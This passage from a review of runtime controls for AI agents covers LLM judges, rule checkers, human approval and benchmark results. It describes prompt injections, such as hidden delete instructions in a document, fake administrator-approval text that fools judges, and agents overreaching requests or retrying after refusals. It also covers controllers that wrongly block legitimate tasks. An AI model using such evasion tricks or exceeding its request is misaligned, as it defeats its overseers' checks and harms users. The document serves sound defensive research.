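| Random sampling that assumes independence | 60.0–70.2% | 100% |
| A separate yes-or-no threshold for each fact | 70.2–93.9% | 96.9–100% |

The new method took an average of 221 milliseconds on these tasks and Praline took 1,015. On problems about leaks in cryptographic software, the new method was slower, at 1,927 milliseconds compared with 330.

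These percentages measure how closely each method matches an exact worst-case calculation, not how many leaks it prevented. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the probabilities at random, added a final data-sharing step to each Intercode run, and left out tasks too large for the exact calculation. The sampling method was also at a disadvantage because it drew each probability from between its lower and upper limits. When it used the upper limits in a second experiment, it blocked 83.0% to 95.8% of the over-limit actions. Much of the difference in the table therefore probably comes from that choice rather than from assuming independence.

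Worst-case bounds also become useless over long runs. If an agent combines 100 files, each with a 1% chance of being sensitive, the bound on the chance that at least one is sensitive reaches 100%, although the actual chance would be 63% if the files were independent. The method also assumes that attackers cannot influence when the detection and removal tools fail. That is a strong assumption for agents that read strangers' emails, because an attacker could word a message to get past the detector. Finally, someone must specify in advance what each command does to data. This is easy for copying a file, but agents write new scripts as they go, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues accept that nobody can model those beforehand.

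### How much of the world must a model cover?

For all these designs, the world outside a laboratory may be too complicated to model accurately enough, and a proof about the model would then be a poor guide to what will happen. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. A model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is poor. An AI that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must operate in a world predictable enough to model. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit.

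The first reply is right, but the formula for repeated errors shows that the guarantee may weaken until it is worthless. The second is less convincing, because an agent may plan well using knowledge that nobody can audit because it is inside a neural network. Causing harm can also take less foresight than guaranteeing safety, since a thief needs only one method that works and a guarantee has to cover all of them. The third is true of every approach, but it doesn't supply the missing model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest listing everything a person might do and proving safety for each possibility, but a list long enough to be realistic may rule out every useful action.

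Some useful guarantees need only a small model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably refuse a login without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computer chips that provably work in only one place. Each rule concerns a device with a few known operations. The limit on committed money in the trading example also needs only a small model, provided the broker keeps each order within its maximum cost.

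The rent belongs in this group too, since the model needs only the balance, the amount due and the largest fee that the bank can charge. It doesn't cover whether the assistant's emails are wise. If the bank ever deducts a fee larger than the model's maximum, the controller should stop relying on the model and switch to its fallback. Refusing every payment would protect the balance but leave the rent unpaid, so even here the fallback has to be an action, such as paying the rent at once, and somebody has to choose it in advance.

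## When must someone judge the purpose of an action?

Records can show a bank balance, but not whether an email contains personal data or whether the user asked for a deletion. The first question depends on the email's meaning, as with the assistant's personal-data rule. The second depends on what the user wanted, and therefore on the purpose of the action.

Designers can sometimes replace the judgment with a factual check, such as whether the user's request names the file being deleted. But suppose the user writes, "Tidy up my Forecasts folder." The request names no file and doesn't mention deletion, yet the user may have wanted old drafts deleted. Someone has to judge that, usually a language model or a person. A confirmation button would give the controller a recorded yes or no, but a person would still have to make the judgment.

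### Google's semantic governance policies

In November 2026, Google was offering a language-model judge in preview under the name semantic governance policies. A company writes its rules in plain English, and the judge applies them without translating them into a policy language. The design comes from research by Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

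The judge receives each tool call that the agent's model proposes, along with the user's current request, the company's rules, a list of the available tools and the conversation so far. According to Google Cloud, the judge checks whether the call matches the user's request and whether it complies with the rules. The call must pass both checks, though a company can turn off the first.

Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* describes Google's example of a finance team's agent, which can search files, send email and delete drafts. Its one rule is that unreleased results may go only to company addresses before the earnings announcement. The judge allows an email to the company's financial controller and refuses one to an outside investor. In a third case, the agent reads a planning document with hidden instructions to delete the drafts in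 a folder. The agent has permission to delete drafts, and no rule forbids it, but the judge refuses because the user did not ask for a deletion. An execution controller that used only the action and the recorded history could not tell this deletion from one the user wanted.

When the judge refuses a call, Google's software replaces it in the model's response with a denial message, so the tool never receives the request. By default, the message includes the judge's reason, which the agent can pass on to the user. The software also logs each verdict, and Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* describes a dry-run mode that records verdicts without blocking anything. The judge does not evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece, so an agent has to call its model without streaming.

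Deepti Sehrawat, a Google software engineer quoted by Help Net Security, warns, "Because verdicts come from an LLM, which is probabilistic, they may vary." This weakens the kind of audit that Faramesh allows. An auditor can read the judge's reason for a decision, but rerunning the same call might produce a different one.

The judge also depends on what the conversation contains. Sehrawat advises companies to put facts such as the earnings date in the agent's instructions. In another example from Google Cloud, a rule forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's approval. The user writes that the manager has approved a $50,000 budget, and the judge accepts this as documented approval without anyone checking with the manager. EBL-Core could instead require the approval itself as evidence.

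Google Cloud advises companies to set exact limits, such as a maximum credit of $50 per interaction, because language models handle them better than words such as "reasonable" and "expensive". But ordinary code can enforce a $50 limit and will give the same answer every time. A language model judge is therefore probably most reliable on rules that code could enforce instead. A request to tidy a folder remains hard to judge because it sets no exact limit.

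### False blocks and misses

A judge often returns a score, and the controller has to turn that score into a decision. Suppose a judge rates each call as high, medium or low risk, and tests on calls with known answers give these invented results:

| Rating | Share of violating calls | Share of compliant calls |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.5% |
| Medium | 30% | 1.5% |
| Low | 10% | 98% |

A controller that blocks only calls rated high misses 40% of violations and has a false-block rate of 0.5%. If it also blocks calls rated medium, misses fall to 10% and the false-block rate rises to 2%. Blocking a random half of the medium-rated calls gives 25% misses and a false-block rate of 1.25%. To miss no violations, the controller would have to block every call.

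Ray applies a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to show which of these choices are the best available. The controller should start with the ratings that are most typical of violations, as measured by this ratio:

share of violating calls with the rating ÷ share of compliant calls with the rating

The ratio is 120 for high, 20 for medium and about 0.1 for low. Any rule that uses only these ratings and misses 10% of violations has a false-block rate of at least 2%. The best achievable combinations of missed violations and false blocks form a frontier. The text that the judge reads also has a frontier. A better model may come closer to it, but no model or committee of models can pass it. Only new information can move that frontier, and it doesn't always help.

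Even a good judge makes many wrong blocks when violations are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 calls break the rules, and the controller blocks both high and medium ratings:

violations stopped = 10 × 0.90 = 9

compliant calls blocked = 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

share of blocks that are correct = 9 ÷ 209 ≈ 4%

A person who reviewed the blocked calls would find about one violation in every 23 calls. Blocking only calls with high ratings would raise the share of correct blocks to about 11%, but four violations would pass instead of one.

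Anthropic faced this choice with Claude Code's Auto Mode. According to company figures reported by gu-log (2026), the first stage of review wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of a separate set of 52 actions in which the agent had gone too far. With a second stage, false blocks fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. In the invented example, adding the second stage would reduce the number of compliant calls blocked from about 850 to about 40, and the number of violations stopped from about nine to about eight. That tradeoff may be a good one for coding, where users can often undo a mistake, but a poor one for large bank transfers.

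Such rates also depend on which calls are tested. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 scenarios that varied how specific the request was and how far the effects could spread. Auto Mode missed 81% of the actions that should have been blocked and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the others. Even among the 160 of 253 actions that reached the final stage of review, the miss rate was 70.3%. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checking, so the labels may contain errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the judge may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous.

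### What Ray's 23 judges could do

Ray had 23 models score the risk of 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 from users and 35 from attackers. The models saw only the instruction, not the conversation or the tool call, so they had to rely on its wording. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen attacker's instruction scored higher than a randomly chosen user's instruction 66% to 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. No model was clearly better than Gemma-2-9B, at 81%, but the test usually could not detect differences smaller than about 10 percentage points.

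For a second test that supplied the missing context, Ray made 123 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same action and the same instruction, but the instruction came from the user in the authorized case and from a tool's output in the unauthorized one. A judge that read only the action would be right half the time. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized case the higher score in 96.7% of pairs, a model with 3 billion did so in 56.1%, and one with half a billion did no better than chance. Information about an instruction's origin can therefore help a great deal, but only if the judge can use it.

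A company may want a guarantee that the judge will miss no more than, say, 5% of violations. Ray uses a method called conformal risk control, which chooses a blocking threshold from known violations. If a threshold misses k of n known violations, the method accepts it only if

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target miss rate

With a 5% target, the method made all 23 judges block everything because the sample was too small. Ray split the 35 violations in half, so each calibration used 17 or 18. Even a judge that missed none of 18 would score 1 ÷ 19, or 5.3%, which is above the target. At a 10% target, the threshold had to catch every known violation. Gemma-2-9B then missed only 1% of violations in the test but blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

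Long runs need more examples of known violations. To keep the chance of a miss in a ten-call run below 5%, the simplest version of the method sets a target of 0.5% for each call, which requires at least 199 examples. Ray also gives a version that calibrates on whole runs and so doesn't need a target ten times stricter.

The guarantee holds only on average, and only if future violations resemble the known ones. An attacker can make them different. Ray added a short, false statement of administrator approval to the text the judge reads. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested this way.

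### What the agent does after a refusal

These calculations treat each call separately, but a refusal can change what the agent proposes next. Two agents can behave identically when nothing stops them, but after a refusal one may give up while the other tries another violation. Recordings made without a controller would be the same for both. Ray uses this to prove that no analysis of those recordings and the judge's scores can determine how well the judge will work in use.

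The best decision therefore has to include the cost of what follows. In Ray's model, the controller should block a call when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

p is the probability that the call breaks a rule, λ is the loss from a miss, and w is the loss from a false block. Γ is the additional future loss from blocking instead of allowing. Let λ be 100 and w be 1. If blocking has no effect on later calls, Γ is zero and the controller should block whenever p is at least about 1%. If a refusal tends to provoke disguised attempts that add an expected loss of 10, the threshold rises to about 11%. If a refusal usually ends an attack, Γ is negative and the controller should block more readily.

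Ray also ran an agent with judges attached. Without a judge, 45 attacks succeeded across 949 runs. One judge reduced this to four by blocking 78% of calls, but task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. Another blocked only 12% of calls and kept completion at 24.3%, but 30 attacks succeeded, and the reduction from 45 could be due to chance.

In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter judge and five succeeded only with it. For the milder judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray treats the attacks that succeeded only with a judge as proof that refusals changed the agent's behavior. If the agent's choices also vary randomly between runs, some of these attacks may have succeeded by chance. Either way, a company should test a judge with the agent running and free to respond.

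### A person as the judge

A person can supply information that none of the texts contain. The user knows whether they wanted a deletion, and can phone the plumber to check a new account number. But this helps only if the person pays attention and understands the prompt.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone does not prove that users are careless, because most prompts concern harmless commands. In the invented example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of calls.

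Anthropic also ran a controlled test, which gives stronger evidence. Hyrax reports that 143 of 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, caught a dangerous command, while Auto Mode's judge blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since people missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result, so independent tests would be valuable.

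*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command, such as one that runs a script, but not its effect. A few had both problems.

Another difficulty is that people may approve actions they never requested. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action, and a model reviewed the actions for a second group. The third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

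The group with standing rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group asked to approve each action and 14.5 points less than the group with a model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133. Too many prompts can't easily explain these approvals, because this group saw an average of 10.9 prompts, while the group asked to approve each action saw 18.

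Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counts an action as excessive if it was outside the original request, but a user may see an unexpected action and decide to accept it. The user's response to a confirmation prompt shows only whether they want the action now, not whether they originally asked for it.

A person who reviews the calls a judge blocks can also approve violations that the judge had stopped. In the invented example, the judge blocks 209 calls, including nine of the ten violations. If a reviewer checked every blocked call and caught only 13.6% of violations, as in Anthropic's test, they would stop about one of the nine and approve the other eight. A reviewer who saw fewer and clearer prompts might do much better. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited resource that unnecessary questions use up before a dangerous action arrives. Its results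 come from a model of reviewers, not from a study of people.

Designers have several ways to use that budget better. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends showing an action's consequences and whether the user can reverse it, and letting users rule out an entire approach instead of refusing one step at a time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, rotating reviewers between tasks, and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from an approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites evidence that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs. Faramesh's single-action permissions address this problem.

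### GRACE: a separate governor that reasons

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose neither a fixed rule nor a judge that simply returns a verdict. They argue that most agents use a single opaque process to decide both what would achieve the goal and what is morally acceptable. GRACE separates these decisions:

1. The Moral Module uses deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation and permission, to work out which kinds of action are acceptable in the situation.
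2. The Decision-Making Module contains the agent, which chooses the most effective specific action of an acceptable kind.
3. The Guard checks that action and prevents it from running if it is not acceptable.

A Moral Advisor, which could be a person or an expert committee, corrects mistakes through feedback. The advisor identifies which action was wrong, why it was wrong and what kind of action the advisor expected instead.

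In their example, a patient hints at self-harm while talking to an AI therapy assistant about sleep. The Moral Module might require the assistant to assess the risk, and the agent would then choose the words. If the assistant kept talking about sleep, the Advisor could report that this was wrong because the patient had hinted at self-harm. The Moral Module could then apply that reason to similar cases.

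The governor reasons about what the agent ought to do, without having to infer the agent's goal. Its reasons are explicit, so a patient or clinician can challenge a particular one. That is harder with a language model, because its explanation may not be what produced its verdict.

But logic covers only the middle of the process. Before it applies, something must recognise the hint of self-harm in the patient's words. Afterwards, the Guard must decide whether a reply counts as assessing the risk. Jahn and colleagues describe matching specific actions to general kinds as part of the central challenge, and they don't specify how the Guard should work. If the Guard uses a language model, it will again produce false blocks and misses. Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept implementations but leave a full empirical evaluation to later work.

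### Fixed limits around a judge

A language model can consider meaning and purpose, but it may read the same malicious text as the agent and reach a different verdict tomorrow. A person can know things that neither model knows, but becomes less reliable as the prompts accumulate. Neither is a good sole defence against a large loss, so it makes sense to add the judge in the way that EBL-Core adds its everyday layer of policy, with the power to refuse more actions but not to override the fixed rules:

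permit = (fixed rules permit) and (judge permits)

Suppose transfers are capped at $500 per recipient and $1,000 a day in total, and a judge then decides whether the user asked for each payment. If an attacker fools the judge every time, the loss is still at most $1,000 a day. That limit would disappear if the judge could grant exceptions to the caps. However, the two checks together block more legitimate payments than either would alone, because each payment has to pass both.

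In Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026), a customer with a $149 order tells a support agent to refund $10,000. A check outside the model can block the refund because it exceeds a fixed transaction limit. The limit would not stop a $149 refund to a customer who wasn't entitled to one. Entitlement may depend on what the customer wrote about the damage, which a judge could assess.

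*Think Before You Act* (2026) also combines the two, but its limits are not final. Its system, JevAct, uses code to check facts in the tools' records and a separate model to answer yes-or-no questions about the conversation. The model's answer counts as a no only if the probability of a yes is 5% or less, so uncertain cases pass. If either check finds a problem, the agent may revise its proposal. But after two revisions, the next proposal runs without another check, even if the code found the violation. This prevents the system from getting stuck and may be acceptable when the aim is to help an agent correct honest mistakes, but for a spending cap, the code's refusal would have to be final.

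The combined design can also ask a person to approve only a few actions. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes fixed rules for outgoing links, a fast rule-based check and a model that reviews commands, with user confirmation before high-impact actions. According to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026), Google's Workspace servers for agents require confirmation before an agent sends email, changes who can open a file or makes bulk edits. Changes to file sharing may be rare enough for users to read each prompt. But an assistant that sends 50 emails a day would produce the kind of long series of similar prompts in which Anthropic's testers caught the fewest dangerous commands. A fixed rule could let the assistant email approved colleagues without asking and require confirmation only for new recipients.

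## What do experiments show about safety and usefulness?

A controller that refuses everything stops every attack but completes no tasks, so a safety figure means little without a measure of usefulness beside it. Researchers who test controllers mostly report five quantities:

- completed tasks, meaning the share that end with the right result
- forbidden actions that took effect
- successful attacks, meaning the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal came about
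- legitimate actions that the controller blocked
- added delay or cost

Any of these measures can mislead. A low attack rate may only mean the attacks were weak, and a count of forbidden actions depends on who wrote the rules. Delay includes more than the few milliseconds Fatmi measured for a decision, because an agent has to plan again after a refusal. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), a scripted planner that ignored the policy needed a median of two extra tool calls and one extra round of planning.

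Many of the experiments use τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark from 2024, or its successor τ²-bench. The agent works for an airline, a shop or a phone company. It receives a written policy and tools that read and change a database, and a language model plays the customer. At the end, software checks whether the database is in the correct state. In the phone-company tasks, the customer must carry out some steps on their own phone. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports that the right response is to refuse a forbidden change in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and to make a permitted one in the other 26.

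Both benchmarks also measure consistency, using pass^k, the probability that k separate attempts at a task all succeed. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and an agent that solves each task half the time both complete 50% of attempts. But pass^4 is 50% for the first and about 6% for the second.

### Four checks for an airline agent

The airline's cancellation tool in τ²-bench will cancel a reservation even if the policy forbids it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that 78% of the failures they observed with gpt-4o-mini were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error.

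Blocking an action can therefore raise task success. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a ticket that can't be cancelled under the policy. Without a controller, the agent cancels it, the tool reports success, and the task has failed whatever the agent does next. If a controller blocks the cancellation, the ticket stays valid and the agent can still explain the policy to the customer, which is the correct outcome. The gain depends partly on the scoring, because this benchmark counts the violation as a failed task. If a benchmark measured only whether customers got what they asked for, the controller would lower the score.

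Reddy and colleagues wrote four checks as short Python functions that read the proposed call and the database. Each refusal includes the reason. The checks fail open, so if one crashes, the call goes ahead. The researchers chose this to avoid false blocks, but Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite. The table compares the refusals, pooled over several runs, with the benchmark's reference solutions. A refusal counts as correct if the reference solution also avoids the change.

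| Check | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The reservation must be eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| The agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage changes must follow the allowance rules | 42 | 2 |
| The number of passengers must not change | 9 | 9 |

The researchers ran each of the 50 airline tasks five times. Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). In a repeat with 15 new runs per task, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. Consistency improved more. The pass^5 score, which counts a task only if all five runs succeed, rose from 8.0% to 26.0%.

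Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked an action. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change in the other 24 could be due to chance. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation. Agents with the checks solved it in all 16 attempts, while no setup without them solved it more than once in 16. The check reads the database, so the lie doesn't affect it.

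In another task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five times. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a general problem, since blocking unsafe actions one at a time does not ensure that the agent completes the task safely. Checks also did not help where the tools already enforced the policy. On eight retail tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with checks. The difference could be due to chance, although a bug in one check did block some corrected requests. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of tool use, a check for valid calls refused no calls in 200 tasks.

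Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation check with almost all of the gain, but their other results don't fit that claim well. When they removed that check from a set of five, success fell by only two points, and removing any one of the other four raised it by three to six. Differences this small may be noise, so it is unclear which checks helped.

A stronger agent, gpt-5.2, also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%. This test was run only once, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. In both tests, the checks were written for the same policy and evaluated on the same 50 tasks, and the repeat with gpt-4o-mini changed only the random seeds. Part of the gain may also come from the reasons given with each refusal, which work as advice to the agent.

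Yu and colleagues attribute the slight drop in retail success under Nomos to the sequence of the agent's steps. The shop allows only one modification per order, so an agent that changes the items first cannot then change the address, with or without a controller.

### LeanGuard and the meaning of zero

In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 rules for airline, retail and telecom tasks in Lean 4, which Tether also uses. They proved that their decision procedure matches the formal meaning of the rules. They then ran each of 278 tasks once per model and condition, using five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters.

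| Result over all five models | No controller | Refusal only | Refusal with the rule and a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that took effect | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls stopped | None | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | Not applicable | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |
| Runs that a model judge flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

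LeanGuard's violation counts are zero because it runs only calls that satisfy its rules, and Sankar and colleagues counted violations using the same rules. Any controller that applied those rules correctly would score zero, even if the rules misstated the airline's policy. The zeros confirm that the software worked, but the useful evidence is the number of completed tasks and how faithfully the rules express the policy.

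The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 runs, or about 2%. The true number is probably higher, because a recording of an unguarded run cannot show whether the customer had consented. Refusals without an explanation lowered task success by 3.8 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Refusals with an explanation lowered it by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance.

Explaining refusals reduced the number of blocked calls and helped agents meet the missing requirement, for instance by asking the customer to confirm. The effect on task success is less certain, since the two-point difference between the refusal conditions could be due to chance. The largest model completed 71.2% of tasks with explanations and 75.9% without. But in 35 of the 43 tasks it solved only without explanations, it received no refusal in the run with explanations. Results vary so much between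 runs that one model's results are weak evidence of an effect.

LeanGuard had permitted every call that the judge flagged, so the flags are evidence about whether its rules match the policy. Some flags were mistakes, such as 18 objections to turning on roaming for customers whose records showed they were abroad. Others exposed gaps in the rules, which didn't cover transferring a customer to a human too early. Some arose because the model that simulated customers' confirmations sometimes recorded them wrongly, so the rules were applied to incorrect facts. The judge was the largest of the five models tested, so it also graded its own runs.

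Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a collection of attacks on agents in several kinds of work. They let the agents read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks, where the user makes the malicious request, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. For attacks hidden in other material, it fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because tasks such as booking a trip require changing records. In about half of the tasks the agents no longer completed, LeanGuard had refused to let them register a patient.

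Telecom is the exception because its ordinary tasks rarely require changes, so completion stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Across all the DTap tasks, 289 attacks still succeeded with LeanGuard. In each case the harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false diagnosis or a misreported bill, and the agent changed no records.

### ActGov and the price of a stopped attack

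In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write and revise rules over ten rounds, with human review. A solver checked the rules for contradictions and gaps. At run time, a language model answers narrow questions, such as whether a recipient came from an untrusted source, and the system applies fixed rules to the answers to make the decision. The researchers developed the rules on half of the attack cases in AgentDojo and AgentDyn and tested them on the other half.

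| Agent's model | AgentDojo attacks that succeed, without and with ActGov | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeed | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 6.9% and 0% | 85.7% and 71.4% | 4.6% and 0.4% | 66.7% and 66.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.1% and 0% | 85.7% and 73.5% | 3.6% and 0.4% | 65.0% and 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% and 0% | 87.8% and 75.5% | 8.6% and 0.7% | 76.7% and 60.0% |
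| GPT-4o mini | 3.6% and 0% | 65.3% and 61.2% | 11.1% and 0.7% | 46.7% and 43.3% |

The completion figures are for runs without an attack. Few attacks succeeded even without ActGov, far fewer than against the unprotected agent in the Kairos experiment. ActGov could therefore lower the attack success rate only slightly, and the near-zero rates are weak evidence of how it would perform against stronger attacks.

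Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If one AgentDyn task in 1,000 contained an attack, ActGov would stop about eight attacks that would otherwise succeed against the DeepSeek agent in 100,000 tasks. But the agent would also fail nearly 17,000 ordinary tasks that it would otherwise complete, or about 2,000 for each attack stopped. That could still be worthwhile if a successful attack empties a bank account and a failed task only wastes a minute. With Qwen3.6-flash, the agent completed as many ordinary AgentDyn tasks with ActGov as without it.

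The AgentDyn completion rates also appear to cover all 60 of its user tasks, since every rate corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 60. If so, the attacks used to develop the rules probably involved many of the same user tasks as the test.

Rules developed on one benchmark worked badly on the other. The DeepSeek agent completed 10.0% of ordinary AgentDyn tasks with rules from AgentDojo, and 22.4% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with rules from AgentDyn. No attack succeeded in either case, because ActGov blocked most actions its rules did not cover. Human review of the rules may also matter. When a model developed the AgentDyn rules without it, using half the training cases and five rounds, the completion rate ranged from 28.3% to 53.3% depending on which model wrote them.

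### Outside tests and newer models

Nobody appears to have independently repeated the experiments on Reddy's checks, LeanGuard or ActGov. The closest test is of ToolGuard, a system that turns a written policy into Python checks. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested it on the same 50 airline tasks with three more capable agents. The table gives the share of tasks solved in all four attempts.

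| Agent | All tasks, without and with ToolGuard | Tasks that require a refusal | Tasks that require a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46.0% and 52.0% | 75.0% and 87.5% | 19.2% and 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% and 58.0% | 95.8% and 100% | 50.0% and 19.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.0% and 44.0% | 75.0% and 79.2% | 23.1% and 11.5% |

With ToolGuard, all three agents refused forbidden requests more reliably, but two of them completed fewer permitted changes. The average success rate per attempt fell for all three. ToolGuard blocked between 71% and 79% of the changes the agents proposed. Its checks do not use the conversation, but 29 of the 43 airline requirements depend on what the customer said or on earlier steps.

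The results may differ from Reddy's because the rules differed in scope. Reddy's four checks covered only conditions that can be checked against the database, whereas ToolGuard was used to enforce more of the policy with too little information. Agents that break more rules also have more to gain from enforcement. With the smaller GPT 5.4-mini, ToolGuard raised the share of tasks solved in all four attempts from 20% to 32%. Kang and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because they were presenting a competing system, a language-model judge that reads the whole conversation. The judge scored higher than ToolGuard with all three agents in the table.

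Zhang and colleagues also tested competing systems. With Progent, at most 0.8% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against any of the four models, consistent with Progent's published results. But the models completed only 38.8% to 81.6% of ordinary tasks on AgentDojo and 3.3% to 21.7% on AgentDyn. In these outside tests, ToolGuard and Progent maintained their safety with new agents better than they maintained their usefulness.

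The figures for CaMeL are harder to trust. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to their own setup, where it completed no AgentDyn tasks and at most 30.6% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks. Kolluri and colleagues had reported a smaller loss on AgentDojo, so the adaptation may have caused much of the failure.

For the stronger models of 2026, the best evidence is about how much restrictions reduce usefulness. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 89 command-line tasks, with models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Under the strictest settings, the operating system limited network access to a list of approved sites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. These limits apply to the effects of a command, whatever tool call it came from.

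Under the restrictions, every combination's task completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose, by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in completion but the largest increase in cost. The restrictions made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, mostly because agents ran out of time or produced wrong solutions, not because they gave up early.

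The losses were also predictable. Before testing any agent, Davidovich and colleagues ran each task's published solution under the strict settings. Agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8% on tasks where that solution still worked, but from 70.3% to 54.5% on tasks where it failed and another permitted solution existed. A company could run the same check on its own routine tasks before tightening a policy.

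Newer models also make mistakes when they check proposed calls against a written policy. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), both GPT-6-luna and Haiku 4.5 missed violations. A model trained specifically for the job still let through about 8% of violations.

### The results side by side

Each row below comes from a different test, so the only fair comparison is between the two figures in a cell.

| Study and agent | Test | Safety, without and with the controller | Usefulness, without and with the controller |
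|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, gpt-4o-mini | τ²-bench, airline | No before-and-after count of violations. The checks refused 132 calls in 250 runs | Tasks completed: 29.6% and 42.0% |
| Sankar and colleagues, five Qwen models, with explanations | τ²-bench, three domains | Runs with a forbidden change: at least 2.0% and 0% | Tasks completed: 72.7% and 70.9% |
| Sankar and colleagues, the same models | DTap, read-only | Direct attacks: 57.9% and 5.9% | Ordinary tasks completed: 53.1% and 12.5% |
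| Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-v4-pro | AgentDyn | Attacks: 8.6% and 0.7% | Ordinary tasks completed: 76.7% and 60.0% |
| Kang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with ToolGuard | τ²-bench, airline | Required refusals, all four attempts: 95.8% and 100% | Required changes, all four attempts: 50.0% and 19.2% |
| Davidovich and colleagues, 12 combinations | Terminal-Bench, 82 solvable tasks | Not measured | Tasks completed: 72.5% and 65.1% |

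Safety improved in every experiment that measured it before and after adding execution controls. Usefulness rose only in the first row, where any violation counts as failing the task. This scoring does not guarantee a gain, since usefulness did not rise in the ToolGuard row, which is scored the same way.

### Long tasks, open tools and persistent agents

False blocks matter more in long tasks. Suppose a controller has a 1% chance of wrongly refusing each legitimate call, independently of the others. An agent that makes 20 such calls has an 18% chance of at least one false block, and one that makes 500 is almost certain to have one. The customer-service conversations are short, and none of these experiments covers work that lasts for days.

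Open-ended computer use is also mostly untested. Sankar and colleagues left out half of DTap's domains, including web browsing, programming and the Windows and macOS desktops, because they had no way to run those applications. In the file-system tasks they ran, LeanGuard stopped 2,728 shell commands because it could not determine what the commands would do. Davidovich and colleagues tested restrictions that cover arbitrary commands, but did not measure how many attacks those restrictions prevent.

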